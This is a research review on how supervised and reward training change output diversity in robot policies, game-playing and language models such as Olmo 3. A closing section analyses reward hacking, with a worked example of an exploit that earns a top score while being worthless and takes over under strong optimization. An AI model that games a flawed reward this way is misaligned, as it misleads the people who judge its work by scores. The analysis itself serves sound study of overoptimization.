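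### Imitation and reward training in the same robot models

Comparing the two kinds of training in the same model avoids many differences in design. In *Many Ways to Succeed*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with π0 and π0.5, two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They trained the models first on demonstrations and then on rewards in simulation. Success rose from 41% to 75% for π0 and from 52% to 77% for π0.5.

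The researchers compared the robot's trajectories within the same task and starting position, allowing for differences in speed. During reward training, trajectories became more alike across all attempts but more varied among the successful ones. Much of the earlier variety came from failed attempts, so pooling all attempts would have hidden the change among successes.

They then gave π0 up to 256 attempts on each of 32 task configurations. The imitation-trained version usually succeeded eventually, so its pass@k approached that of the reward-trained version at large k. With only a few attempts each, the reward-trained version covered far more of the successful behaviors from the imitation-trained version's 256 attempts than the imitation-trained version did. Some of this advantage may reflect a higher success rate, since ten attempts at 75% yield more successes to compare than ten at 41%.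 The result still contradicts the idea that imitation always gives easier access to varied solutions.

In *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026) say that reward training often leaves other robot policies with only one of the behaviors they learned from demonstrations. Their method first looks for distinct behaviors by controlling the policy's noise input, then adds a reward for keeping them distinguishable.

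### One optimal move or all of them

Researchers can list every optimal move in board games small enough to solve by computer, so they can measure variety among correct answers exactly. In the MIT study *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026) used ordinary tic-tac-toe and three variants, played on an extended grid, on the corners of two joined cubes, and on a five-by-five board where four cells forming a square win. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model already trained to follow instructions, on solved positions without reward training.

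Half the fine-tuned models trained on one optimal move per position, and the other half trained on all of them. In both versions of the training data, a position with three optimal moves filled three rows. The single-move version repeated the first move on the solver's list in all three rows, while the other version had a different optimal move in each. Each version came with and without a written explanation of the legal moves.

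For each game, the researchers tested 200 positions, half from the training data and half new, and sampled eight moves per position. They excluded positions where every legal move was optimal. Training on one move greatly improved accuracy but left little variety, and adding written reasoning made play almost deterministic. Training on all optimal moves with written reasoning reached similar accuracy on the training positions and kept much more variety. Without the reasoning, models trained on all optimal moves were often less accurate.

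Some loss of entropy is unavoidable when a model stops making bad moves. To separate this from further collapse, Sha and colleagues calculated the highest entropy that any policy could have at a given accuracy. With n legal moves, k optimal ones and a probability q of playing an optimal move, the ceiling in bits is

H_max(q) = h(q) + q log₂ k + (1 − q) log₂(n − k),

where h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). The first term is the uncertainty about whether the move is optimal. The other two assume that the policy spreads its probability evenly within each group. For a position with seven legal moves, three of them optimal:

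| Policy | Accuracy | Entropy | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays all seven equally | 43% | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| Plays one optimal move 90% of the time and one bad move otherwise | 90% | 0.47 | 2.10 |
| Always plays the same optimal move | 100% | 0 | 1.58 |

Moving from the first policy to 90% accuracy requires a loss of 0.71 bits. The second policy loses 1.63 bits more than its accuracy requires.

In the experiment, entropy usually fell in the first few passes through the data, before accuracy had risen much. Many models ended well below the ceiling, and those trained on all optimal moves stayed closer to it. But entropy estimates from eight samples tend to be too low. For three equally likely moves, the average estimate would be about 1.38 bits instead of 1.58, so part of the gap below the ceiling may come from the measurement.

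The narrow play that Sha and colleagues call a collapse does leave out optimal moves, but it closely matches the distribution of the demonstrations. The solver always chose the first optimal move on its list, so an ideal predictor of that solver would also play a single move. The models trained on all optimal moves give better evidence that predictors fall short of their data. Each of those moves appeared equally often, so an ideal predictor would have reached the ceiling, but these models only came closer to it.

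Raising the temperature did little to restore the lost variety. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.8 increased the diversity of play by 0.727 before fine-tuning, but by only 0.088 after training on single moves. If a model gives one move 10,000 times the probability of another, a temperature of 1.3 still leaves the first move about 1,200 times as likely.

Narrow play also appeared without any change to the model's weights. Written reasoning reduced entropy in 21 of 24 comparisons, often without improving accuracy. After the researchers used an automatic method to improve the original model's prompt, the model played 6 distinct games out of 200 against a simple opponent, down from 96.

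### The correction about text-davinci-002

OpenAI's language model text-davinci-002 was an early and widely discussed example of a model with narrow outputs. In 2022, users found that it kept giving the same answers where an earlier model's answers varied. When one prompt asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favored 97. Many people attributed this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI had described in its research on instruction-following models.

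That explanation was wrong about the training method. According to OpenAI's later list of its models, the company trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that human raters scored 7 out of 7. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* also distinguishes this model from its successor, davinci-003, which did use reinforcement learning against a model of human ratings.

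Later comparisons gave no simple ranking of the models. The successor did not favor 97 on the original prompt, and on several other prompts neither model was consistently narrower than the base model. But some users found the successor much more repetitive in poetry. These tests were small and informal, and next-token entropy can miss a lack of variety across whole poems.

The correction shows that supervised training can produce a narrow model. Later measurements of the supervised stage of the language model Olmo 3 also suggest this. Reward training may still have had an indirect effect on text-davinci-002. An OpenAI researcher said that the highly rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with few if any from base models. If reward-trained models wrote some of those outputs, text-davinci-002 could have become narrow by imitating them.

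### Why imitating selected samples resembles reward training

When raters choose which outputs go into the training data, they change the distribution that the predictor learns to match. Suppose a model produces behavior y with probability p(y), and raters accept it with probability w(y). The accepted data then have the distribution

p₁(y) = p(y) w(y) / Σ p(k) w(k).

A perfect predictor of these data reproduces p₁, so the raters' preferences affect its behavior even though its training never uses a reward. If each new model generates the next batch and the same raters filter it, the distribution after n rounds is proportional to p(y) w(y)ⁿ. This is the optimum of KL-penalized reward training with log w(y) as the reward and β = 1/n.

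The programming example shows the effect if we leave out X and suppose that raters accept A and B 80% of the time and C 50% of the time. The last row instead uses best-of-four selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of four samples and breaks ties at random.

| Training data | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 60.1% | 30.0% | 9.9% |
| One round of filtering | 62.4% | 31.2% | 6.4% |
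| Ten rounds of filtering | 66.6% | 33.3% | 0.1% |
| One round of best-of-four | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0.01% |

One round of best-of-four nearly eliminates C, because C is selected only if all four samples are C. The method uses only the ranking of the scores, so C would be selected just as rarely if it scored 0.79 instead of 0.5. An exploit that fooled the raters would become more common in the same way.

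With unlimited data, A and B keep their proportions no matter how many times the filtering is repeated. But real datasets contain few accepted outputs per prompt, so repeated filtering can lose equally good behaviors by chance, as reward training does.

Within one round of selected imitation, the accepted outputs stay fixed, so training keeps moving the predictor back toward their proportions, as it does with ordinary demonstrations. Selected imitation therefore favors high-scoring behavior, as reward training does, but is less prone to drift until someone collects new samples.

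Chew Chia and colleagues trained each of their truck-unloading policies over several rounds to imitate the best of its own sampled actions. The policy that began with ten demonstrated actions per situation learned to unload trucks faster, but its success rate fell slightly in later rounds. The researchers attribute the decline partly to shrinking variety, because only the initial training had used several actions per situation. The policy that began with ordinary recordings succeeded more often after the extra rounds, but the number of boxes it unloaded per hour hardly changed because its sampled actions were so similar to one another.

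## How much variety do language models lose after reinforcement learning?

Language models can lose more than half of their variety between pretraining and release, but much of that loss may happen before reinforcement learning begins. In a stage-by-stage study of the open model family Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning caused the largest average drops. Reinforcement learning raised the average by about 5 points out of 100 in one line of models and lowered it by about as much in another, although it removed far more variety on particular tasks. Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning leaves a model unable to solve some problems it could solve before.

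### What the measures can and cannot detect

These results depend on how researchers measure variety, because the same training can raise one common measure and lower another. Token entropy measures how spread out the model's choice of each next token is. Summing these entropies over each reply and averaging across replies gives the entropy of the model's whole distribution of replies. A model that writes longer replies can therefore have more possible replies overall, even if it chooses each token from a narrower range.

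*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models, drawing 100 replies to each prompt. On story writing, Google's Gemma 3 had about 8.7 effective choices per token in its base version and 2.2 in its tuned version, but its total entropy rose by 29%. On mathematics, where the tuned model has less reason to elaborate, both figures fell sharply.

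Token entropy also doesn't show whether a model is choosing between synonyms or between ideas. Cheng and colleagues compared it with semantic diversity, or how much the replies differed in meaning, controlling for task and length. The same increase in token entropy went with a nearly three times larger increase in semantic diversity, measured in log-odds, in tuned models than in base models. So a given entropy doesn't indicate the same amount of variety before and after tuning. They compared only base and finished models, so their results don't show which training stage made the difference.

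Another approach is to count distinct word sequences across several answers to one prompt. A version that corrects for length is

EAD = U / (V × [1 − (1 − 1/V)^T]),

where T is the number of sequences in all the answers, U is how many of them are different, and V is the size of the model's vocabulary. The denominator is the number of different sequences that T random draws from V possibilities would give on average. This measure is blind to meaning, and sixteen paraphrases of one idea can score well on it. In the Olmo 3 study, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that the score for short stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80 during training, while the stories became much more alike in content.

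To detect that likeness, they used embeddings. A separate network turns each answer into a list of numbers, e, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The diversity of K answers is then 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

D = 1 − [2/(K(K−1))] Σ cos(e_i, e_j).

The embedding distance between answers is 0 if they are all the same and near 1 if they are unrelated. It reflects differences in topic and content well, but nonsense and wrong answers also raise it, and it may be small between two different methods of solving the same equation.

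The Vendi score expresses the same similarities as an effective number of distinct outputs. It is

VS = exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i),

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of the K-by-K table of similarities divided by K. They add up to 1, so the score is the exponential of an entropy. Sixteen identical answers score 1, and sixteen unrelated ones score 16.

The number of effective outputs can be lower than the number of distinct methods. Suppose eight answers use one method and eight use another, with identical wording within each group. The score would be 2 if the two texts had a similarity of 0. But two solutions to the same problem share its numbers and most of its vocabulary, and at a similarity of 0.8 the score is only 1.4. Karouzos and colleagues report 1.3 effective outputs on grade-school mathematics for one finished model and conclude that its sixteen answers contain hardly more semantic diversity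 than one. That may be right, but a score of 1.3 doesn't rule out a second method.

Pass@k ignores all of this and records only whether at least one of k answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, its pass@k on that problem is 15% at k = 16 and 92% at k = 256, so large values of k can reveal rare successes that barely affect accuracy. Pass@k doesn't measure how many different methods the correct answers use, so a model that always gives the same correct proof gets a perfect score.

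### Human feedback compared with supervised fine-tuning

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) provides the early controlled evidence. It compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and also with best-of-N selection applied without further training. RLHF produced less varied outputs than supervised fine-tuning. Several answers to the same prompt differed less from one another, and answers to different prompts were also more uniform in manner.

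Later results are mostly consistent with this. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) tested Llama and Qwen models on MT-Bench, a set of conversational prompts, and found that RLHF reduced diversity in most settings but not all. The paper's method, which raises entropy while keeping quality above a set level, produced more diverse and higher-quality responses than RLHF in every setting tested. If that result holds up, ordinary RLHF reduces diversity more than is necessary to achieve its gains in quality.

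Comparing a model after reinforcement learning with its supervised fine-tuned version can't show how much variety the supervised stage had already removed. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) finds that this stage also reduces diversity, and attributes the loss to the standard cross-entropy objective. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured diversity at each stage of a controlled training pipeline and found that the supervised and reward-based stages affected token-level diversity and the diversity of whole outputs differently. A study that measured only one kind of diversity could attribute the loss to the wrong stage.

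### Thirteen versions of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues could follow the loss of variety through a full training process because the developers of Olmo 3 publish the model after every stage. The researchers tested the base model, which has learned only to predict text, and twelve versions from three lines of further training. All thirteen have 7 billion parameters.

The Think line begins with supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The second stage is direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses recorded pairs of answers to train the model to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, using a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty.

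The Instruct line has the same three stages but different data. Its supervised stage starts from the supervised Think model and trains it further on about 2.2 million examples, which omit the written reasoning and come from a wider range of sources, including several OpenAI models. The six RL-Zero models are trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without the supervised and preference stages.

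Each model wrote 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summarization, programming, mathematics, story writing and questions about contested values. Most tasks had about 500 prompts. The researchers removed any written reasoning before measuring, so the results cover only variety in the final answers. The table gives the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

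| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest loss of variety in both of the longer lines. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the drop in the Think line to its two teachers, which are related models that write in similar ways and so give the student a narrow distribution to match.

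The Instruct line supports this explanation. The supervised Think model had already lost 62 points, and further supervised training on more varied sources recovered 24 of them, leaving a net loss of 38. The same training method therefore narrowed the model and then, with different data, partly reversed the narrowing. But retraining an already narrow model may have its own effects, and the two datasets differ in more than their number of sources.

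Preference optimization reduced diversity slightly in the Think line, which had little left by that stage, and much more in the Instruct line. On news summaries, it removed 53 points of the base model's diversity in one stage. GPT-4.1-mini rated the model's summary above the reference summary 20% of the time before this stage and 95% of the time afterward, so much of the lost variety may have consisted of bad summaries.

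Reinforcement learning had small effects on average, but they varied widely between tasks. In the Instruct line, it removed 37 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, after preference optimization had added 21. Embedding distance on those problems fell from 0.141 to 0.078, probably because they have one dominant method and a right-or-wrong reward concentrates the model on it. In the Think line, reinforcement learning added 11 points on news summaries and 9 on HumanEval, a programming test.

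Karouzos and colleagues suggest that training without a KL penalty let the Think model return to behaviors that earlier stages had suppressed. But the Instruct line was also trained without the penalty, and it lost diversity. They attribute the difference to the state each model was in before this training, which is plausible but untested.

Measuring every stage against the base model understates the effect of later stages. The Instruct model had 62 points of variety left when it entered preference optimization, and it lost 23 of them, or 37%. Reinforcement learning then removed 5 of the remaining 39, or about 13%. Even measured this way, reinforcement learning had the smallest average effect of the three stages.

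### What RL-Zero does and does not establish

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of their variety partly because reinforcement learning changed them little. On one attempt at each GSM8K problem, the base model answered 56% correctly, the RL-Zero models between 50% and 61%, and the finished Think model 93%. The RL-Zero models also stayed close to the base model's accuracy on harder mathematics and on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. These results suggest that reinforcement learning can preserve variety, but they don't show that it alone could make a model as accurate as Think while doing so.

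Karouzos and colleagues also suggest that the kind of reward predicts how much diversity a model loses. A model rewarded for following instructions about format kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, and one rewarded for working code kept 88%. But a second model rewarded for code was more diverse than the first on all eight tasks in summarization, instruction following, stories and contested values, even though it was trained for more steps. So neither the kind of reward nor the length of training determines the loss on its own.

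Stories show why a loss of variety can be hard to judge. Sixteen attempts at a story amounted to 6.9 effective outputs for the base model and 2.6 for the finished Think and Instruct models. Yet GPT-4.1-mini preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. This training helps a reader who wants one good story but gives a reader who asks for sixteen variations on fewer ideas. The RL-Zero models kept their variety but won only about half of their comparisons, as expected, since they were not rewarded for writing well.

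The results are more concerning for questions about contested values, taken from a collection called PRISM, where diversity fell by 78% in both lines. On a separate measure, which uses a model to classify whether one text implies or contradicts another, Think's answers still contradicted each other on balance, while Instruct's no longer did. The researchers couldn't tell whether the contradictions in Think's answers reflected different points of view or inconsistency.

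They also tested whether reasoning before answering caused the loss of variety. They made the Think models skip the reasoning by starting each reply with an empty reasoning section. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 18 percentage points, but variety stayed about as low as before on most tasks. This supports their view that the loss of variety lies in the trained weights.

Their claim that variety recovered on no task is too strong, however. On all three summarization tasks, embedding distance in the finished Think model roughly doubled without the reasoning. On summaries of Reddit posts, it rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. Quality fell there as well, so at least part of the recovered variety probably came from worse summaries.

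### Fewer errors or fewer good answers?

A model loses some variety by making fewer mistakes, as in tic-tac-toe. To separate this effect from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues calculated the embedding distance twice, once over all sixteen answers and once over only the correct ones. If only the first distance falls, the model has mainly dropped its errors, but if both fall by the same amount, the correct answers have become more alike.

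The method requires tasks with answers that a program can check, such as IFEval, which gives instructions with conditions like a minimum number of words. The table compares the base model with the finished models. Its last column shows the drop in variety among correct answers divided by the drop among all answers.

| Test and model | Distance, all answers | Distance, correct answers | Share of the drop that remains |
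|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, Think | 0.349 to 0.196 | 0.333 to 0.187 | 95% |
| IFEval, Instruct | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% |
| GSM8K, Think | 0.172 to 0.051 | 0.135 to 0.050 | 70% |
| GSM8K, Instruct | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP, Think | 0.291 to 0.089 | 0.196 to 0.064 | 65% |
| MBPP, Instruct | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval, Instruct | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% |

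Almost all of the variety lost on IFEval was among acceptable answers, while nearly all of the loss on HumanEval came from errors that the model stopped making. The other tests fell in between.

The study's text gives somewhat different shares, attributing 83% of the loss on IFEval and 38% of the loss on MBPP to genuine narrowing. The MBPP figure is hard to reconcile with the study's own measurements, which give 62% to 65%. Since 38% is about what remains after subtracting those shares from 100%, the text may have mistakenly reported the share due to removed errors. If so, most of the loss on MBPP is genuine narrowing rather than the harmless removal of errors.

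The percentages also make the split look more precise than it is, because a problem enters the calculation for correct answers only if the model solved it at least twice in sixteen attempts. On MBPP, the base model's average accuracy was 19%, compared with 44% for the finished Think model, so their averages for correct answers cover different sets of problems. On HumanEval, the base model solved so few problems that its figure for correct answers comes from a small and probably easy set.

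The researchers also compared the structure of the programs instead of their embeddings. They parsed each correct program into a tree of its parts and measured how much the trees differed. On MBPP, this distance fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in Think and 0.69 in Instruct, which confirms that the programs became less varied. On HumanEval, the distance was 0.59 in both the base model and Instruct, and slightly lower in Think, at 0.53.

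When a model's correct answers become less varied, users benefit less from sampling repeatedly. In majority voting, a program draws several answers and returns the most common one. Voting over sixteen answers raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56% to 80%, while the finished Think model gained only 0.4 points. Think's accuracy was already high, which explains much of that gap. Two models that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems allow a fairer comparison. RL-Zero-Math, whose correct answers were about twice as diverse, gained 15 points from voting, while Think without its reasoning gained 7.

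### How far the Olmo 3 results extend

All thirteen models are the same size and share a base model, and each combination of data and method was trained only once. No two runs differ only in their supervised data. Think and Instruct differ in their teachers, kinds of task, use of reasoning and starting points, so the study can show that losses vary with the data but not which property of the data causes them.

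The researchers sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the base model's recommended setting is 1.0. At 1.0, its average distance was 0.368 instead of 0.323. This difference is small next to a loss of 62%, but the researchers measured it only for the base model. Some of the tests, including HumanEval and IFEval, share 7% to 30% of their text with the training data, but the results on tests with almost no overlap follow the same pattern.

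### Do models lose solutions they once had?

Researchers dispute whether a model that becomes narrower after reinforcement learning can still solve every reasoning problem it solved before. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained on verifiable rewards, across several model families, training algorithms, and benchmarks in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them with many attempts.

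Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and after reinforcement learning it always solves one and never solves the other. Accuracy on a single attempt rises from 10% to 50%. The trained model's pass@k stays at 50% for every k, while the base model's reaches 52% at seven attempts and keeps rising.

Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the trained models' solutions were under the base models. They found that the base models could already produce these solutions, and concluded that the base model limits what this training can achieve. Training on a stronger teacher's outputs, by contrast, could add methods that the model didn't have.

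How much this limit matters depends on what counts as already having a solution. A language model gives every text a nonzero probability, so in the strict sense no training adds a solution. But if training raises a model's chance of solving a problem from one in a million to 90%, a user would reasonably call that a new ability, and no practical number of attempts with the base model would be likely to find a solution. The finding is informative because the base models overtook the trained ones within a number of attempts that researchers could run.

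It is less obvious why reinforcement learning would lower the chance of solving a problem at all. At the exact optimum with a right-or-wrong reward, correct answers to the training questions never become rarer. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) offers evidence about what goes wrong in practice. The researchers trained a Llama and a Qwen model on mathematics and counted how many different final answers each produced during training. They compared this with the count from an equal number of samples from the original model.

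The trained models produced fewer different answers, even to questions they had not yet solved. Every answer to such a question had received a reward of zero, so the reward did not favor one answer over another. The loss of variety must have spread from other questions through the shared parameters. A model that tries fewer different answers to an unsolved question is less likely to find the right one, unless the answers it drops are implausible.

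### Replies to the claim of a limit

Two replies in 2025 challenged the conclusion that reinforcement learning can't go beyond the base model. Researchers at Nvidia argued in ProRL that earlier training runs had been too short. They trained for much longer on a wider range of tasks, using a KL penalty and a periodically reset reference model. They reported that the trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed on every attempt.

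Wen and colleagues questioned the pass@k measure, which counts an answer as correct even if the model reached it by faulty reasoning, and so favors a model that guesses widely. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. When Wen and colleagues also required correct reasoning, the reward-trained model kept its lead at large k on such problems. A weakness of this test is that another language model had to judge the reasoning.

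Gains at large k need as much scrutiny as losses. The base model solved 14% of HumanEval problems within sixteen attempts, and one of the Olmo 3 models that trained longer on code rewards solved 90%. On MBPP, which also consists of short Python problems, the figures were 54% and 53%. Training most likely taught the model the form of answer that HumanEval requires, since better programming should have raised both scores.

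The table shows how the final stage of reinforcement learning affected pass@16 in the other Olmo 3 lines. Pass@16 is the percentage of problems that a model solved at least once in sixteen attempts. CRUXEval tests whether a model can predict a program's output, and TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Test | Base | Think, before and after RL | Instruct, before and after RL |
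|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 75.6 | 78.2, 78.8 | 81.6, 81.2 |
| Geometry | 50.3 | 61.6, 59.7 | 54.9, 63.3 |
| HumanEval | 14.0 | 95.1, 95.7 | 97.0, 98.2 |
| MBPP | 54.0 | 52.8, 58.0 | 53.6, 53.2 |
| CRUXEval | 61.0 | 65.1, 65.5 | 84.5, 76.2 |
| IFEval | 74.1 | 86.7, 91.7 | 89.6, 89.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 28.5 | 13.8, 19.3 | 20.8, 19.6 |

Reinforcement learning lowered the score by more than two points in only one of the fourteen comparisons, Instruct on CRUXEval. Single-attempt accuracy fell there too, from 33% to 18%, so the model had become worse at the task in general rather than only losing rare solutions. In four comparisons the score rose by five points or more.

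Except on TruthfulQA, the finished models also solved about as many problems as the base model or more, despite losing most of their variety. On geometry, supervised fine-tuning in the Think line removed 46% of the diversity but raised pass@16 from 50% to 60%. This fits Yue and colleagues' observation that learning from a teacher can add solutions. A falling diversity score is therefore poor evidence that a model can solve fewer problems.

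However, sixteen attempts are too few to settle the dispute, because the base models' advantage appears with more attempts. Kruszewski and colleagues drew 256 Lean proofs per problem and found that the model trained with ordinary GRPO failed to prove some theorems that the original model could occasionally prove.

Work published in June 2026 has not ended the disagreement. Like ProRL, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training can take a model beyond what its base model can do, in this case by using a curriculum. A curriculum controls the difficulty of the problems during training, usually from easier to harder. This could help because a model has no successful answer to learn from when it never solves a problem, and practice on easier problems can make a first success more likely.

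*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) treats the loss of variety as a problem of training too much. The path-finding experiment by Wang and colleagues fits this view, because its model kept losing correct routes after it had stopped making mistakes on the training pairs. ProRL's success with long runs is also compatible with it if the loss depends on how often the model repeats problems it has already mastered. A long run on new and harder problems would then reduce variety less than a short run that keeps returning to easy ones.

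### Which stage is responsible?

The Olmo 3 results indicate that supervised fine-tuning causes most of the average loss in variety when the training answers come from few sources. The tic-tac-toe study by Sha and colleagues supports this, because its models kept much more variety when they trained on all the optimal moves instead of one. Reinforcement learning may still be partly responsible indirectly, as it may have been for text-davinci-002. DeepSeek-R1, one of the two teachers in the Think line, got its reasoning style from reinforcement learning.

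Preference training reduces variety most when it starts from a model that still gives varied answers. On this reading, the Olmo 3 study and Kirk and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. The RLHF that Kirk and colleagues tested is more like Olmo 3's preference stage than its final stage, because RLHF and the preference stage both learn from judgments about which answer is better. DPO also has the same optimum in theory as reward training with a KL penalty, although it learns from recorded pairs instead of fresh samples. In both studies, training on such judgments narrowed the range of answers from a supervised model that still had variety.

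The evidence that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards reduces variety is weakest on average, but much stronger under particular conditions. It removed almost half of the remaining variety on grade-school mathematics, where one method dominates, and it can make rare solutions disappear even over many attempts. The RL-Zero models suggest that training from a base model need not reduce variety, but their accuracy improved too little to show how much variety a longer and more successful run would remove.

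## Why does concentrating on high scores make a flawed reward worse?

A behavior can score highly because it is good or because the reward overrates it, and reward training makes both kinds more common. As selection gets stronger, overrated behaviors make up more of the behaviors that remain. A predictor never uses the score, so its mistakes aren't biased toward outputs that the reward overrates. It performs an exploit only about as often as its demonstrators did.

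### How selection picks out errors

Suppose an output's score is its true worth plus an error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Outputs with a score of 1 then have an average worth of 0.5 and an average error of 0.5. Outputs with a score of 4 have an average worth of 2 and an average error of 2. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule, which for means of zero is

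E[worth | score = s] = s × Var(worth) / [Var(worth) + Var(error)].

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to come from someone who overestimated the item. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) has a formula for the size of the effect when someone keeps the best-scoring of K candidates. The winner's score overstates its worth by an average of

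(1 − h²) σ κ_K,

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ_K is the average maximum of K standard normal draws. In the example above, the overstatement is about 1.1 with 10 candidates and 2.3 with 1,000.

The same paper gives an example of selecting a harmful change. If a change lowers performance by 1 point and the measurement has a standard deviation of 1 point, the change looks like an improvement 16% of the time. In those cases, the measurement is too high by 1.53 points on average.

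Independent noise alone doesn't explain why training harder can make a model worse. In the normal example, the winner's expected worth keeps rising with K, though more slowly than the score. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) calls independent noise the most fundamental and unavoidable kind of error, but worth falls only if the highest scores go to bad behaviors. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the data used to train a reward model, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. Training then pushes answers past the length where longer stops being better.

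A reward can have such errors and still look accurate. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a calibrated model, fitted to randomized data and checked on separate data, recommends an option that has none of the predicted benefit. The model is accurate where it has plenty of data, but the option that maximizes its prediction lies where it has very little.

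### The exploit in the programming example

The four-behavior example has an error of this kind. The exploit X gets the top score of 1.0 and is worth nothing, while the sound solutions A and B score 0.8 and are worth 0.8. At the optimum of reward training with the usual KL penalty, each behavior's probability is proportional to its share of the demonstrations times exp(R/β). The earlier tables of this optimum left out X. With X included, the results are:

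| β | Share of X | Mean score | True worth | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 0.1% | 0.771 | 0.770 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.13% | 0.778 | 0.776 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 0.21% | 0.789 | 0.787 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.8% | 0.800 | 0.792 | 0.71 |
| 0.05 | 5.7% | 0.811 | 0.754 | 0.82 |
| 0.03 | 47% | 0.893 | 0.427 | 1.03 |
| 0.02 | 96% | 0.992 | 0.031 | 0.19 |

At first, weakening the penalty improves the policy because it removes the half-working program C faster than it adds X. Worth peaks at about 0.793 near β = 0.125, then falls while the score keeps rising. The exploit begins to make up more than half of the policy's output near β = 0.029.

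The change is abrupt because the odds of X against A are multiplied by exp(0.2/β). For the same reason, the exploit's rarity among the demonstrators offers little protection. If only one demonstrator in a million had used X instead of one in a thousand, X would still take over near β = 0.015, which is half the original threshold.

The share of X is still small when worth begins to fall, so a trainer watching the score would see nothing unusual. The correlation between score and worth shows the change more clearly. Among the demonstrators' programs it is 0.94, which would usually count as an excellent reward. The rate at which worth changes as 1/β increases is exactly

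Cov(score, worth),

with the covariance taken over the current policy's own outputs. Selection therefore stops helping when this covariance reaches zero, which is at the peak. By β = 0.1 the correlation is already −0.38, and by β = 0.02 it is almost −1. A reward model tested only on outputs from before training can pass easily and still lead the policy to X. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, also describes this training as exponential tilting and concludes that it can amplify errors when the learned reward departs from true quality.

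Selection has the same effect without any training. Suppose a program samples n solutions from the ideal predictor and returns the one with the highest score. Worth peaks at 0.797 with three samples. The program returns X 9.5% of the time with 100 samples and 63% of the time with 1,000, although the predictor still produces X only once in a thousand attempts.

### Does worth always rise and then fall?

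A general theorem by Khalaf and colleagues describes the shape of this curve for best-of-n selection, exponential tilting and related methods. As selection gets stronger, true worth either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. It can therefore improve steadily, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline steadily. With a single turning point, a trainer who could measure true worth would know when to stop.

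The theorem as stated is too broad, because it allows worth to depend on the score in any bounded way. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and an output is worth 1 if its score is between 0.5 and 0.9 or in the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. Under the tilt exp(R/β), mean worth starts at 0.40, rises to 0.53 at β = 0.2, falls to 0.08 at β = 0.033, and rises again to 0.99 at β = 0.0002. Mean worth does have a single peak if worth itself rises and then falls as the score increases, as in the programming example.

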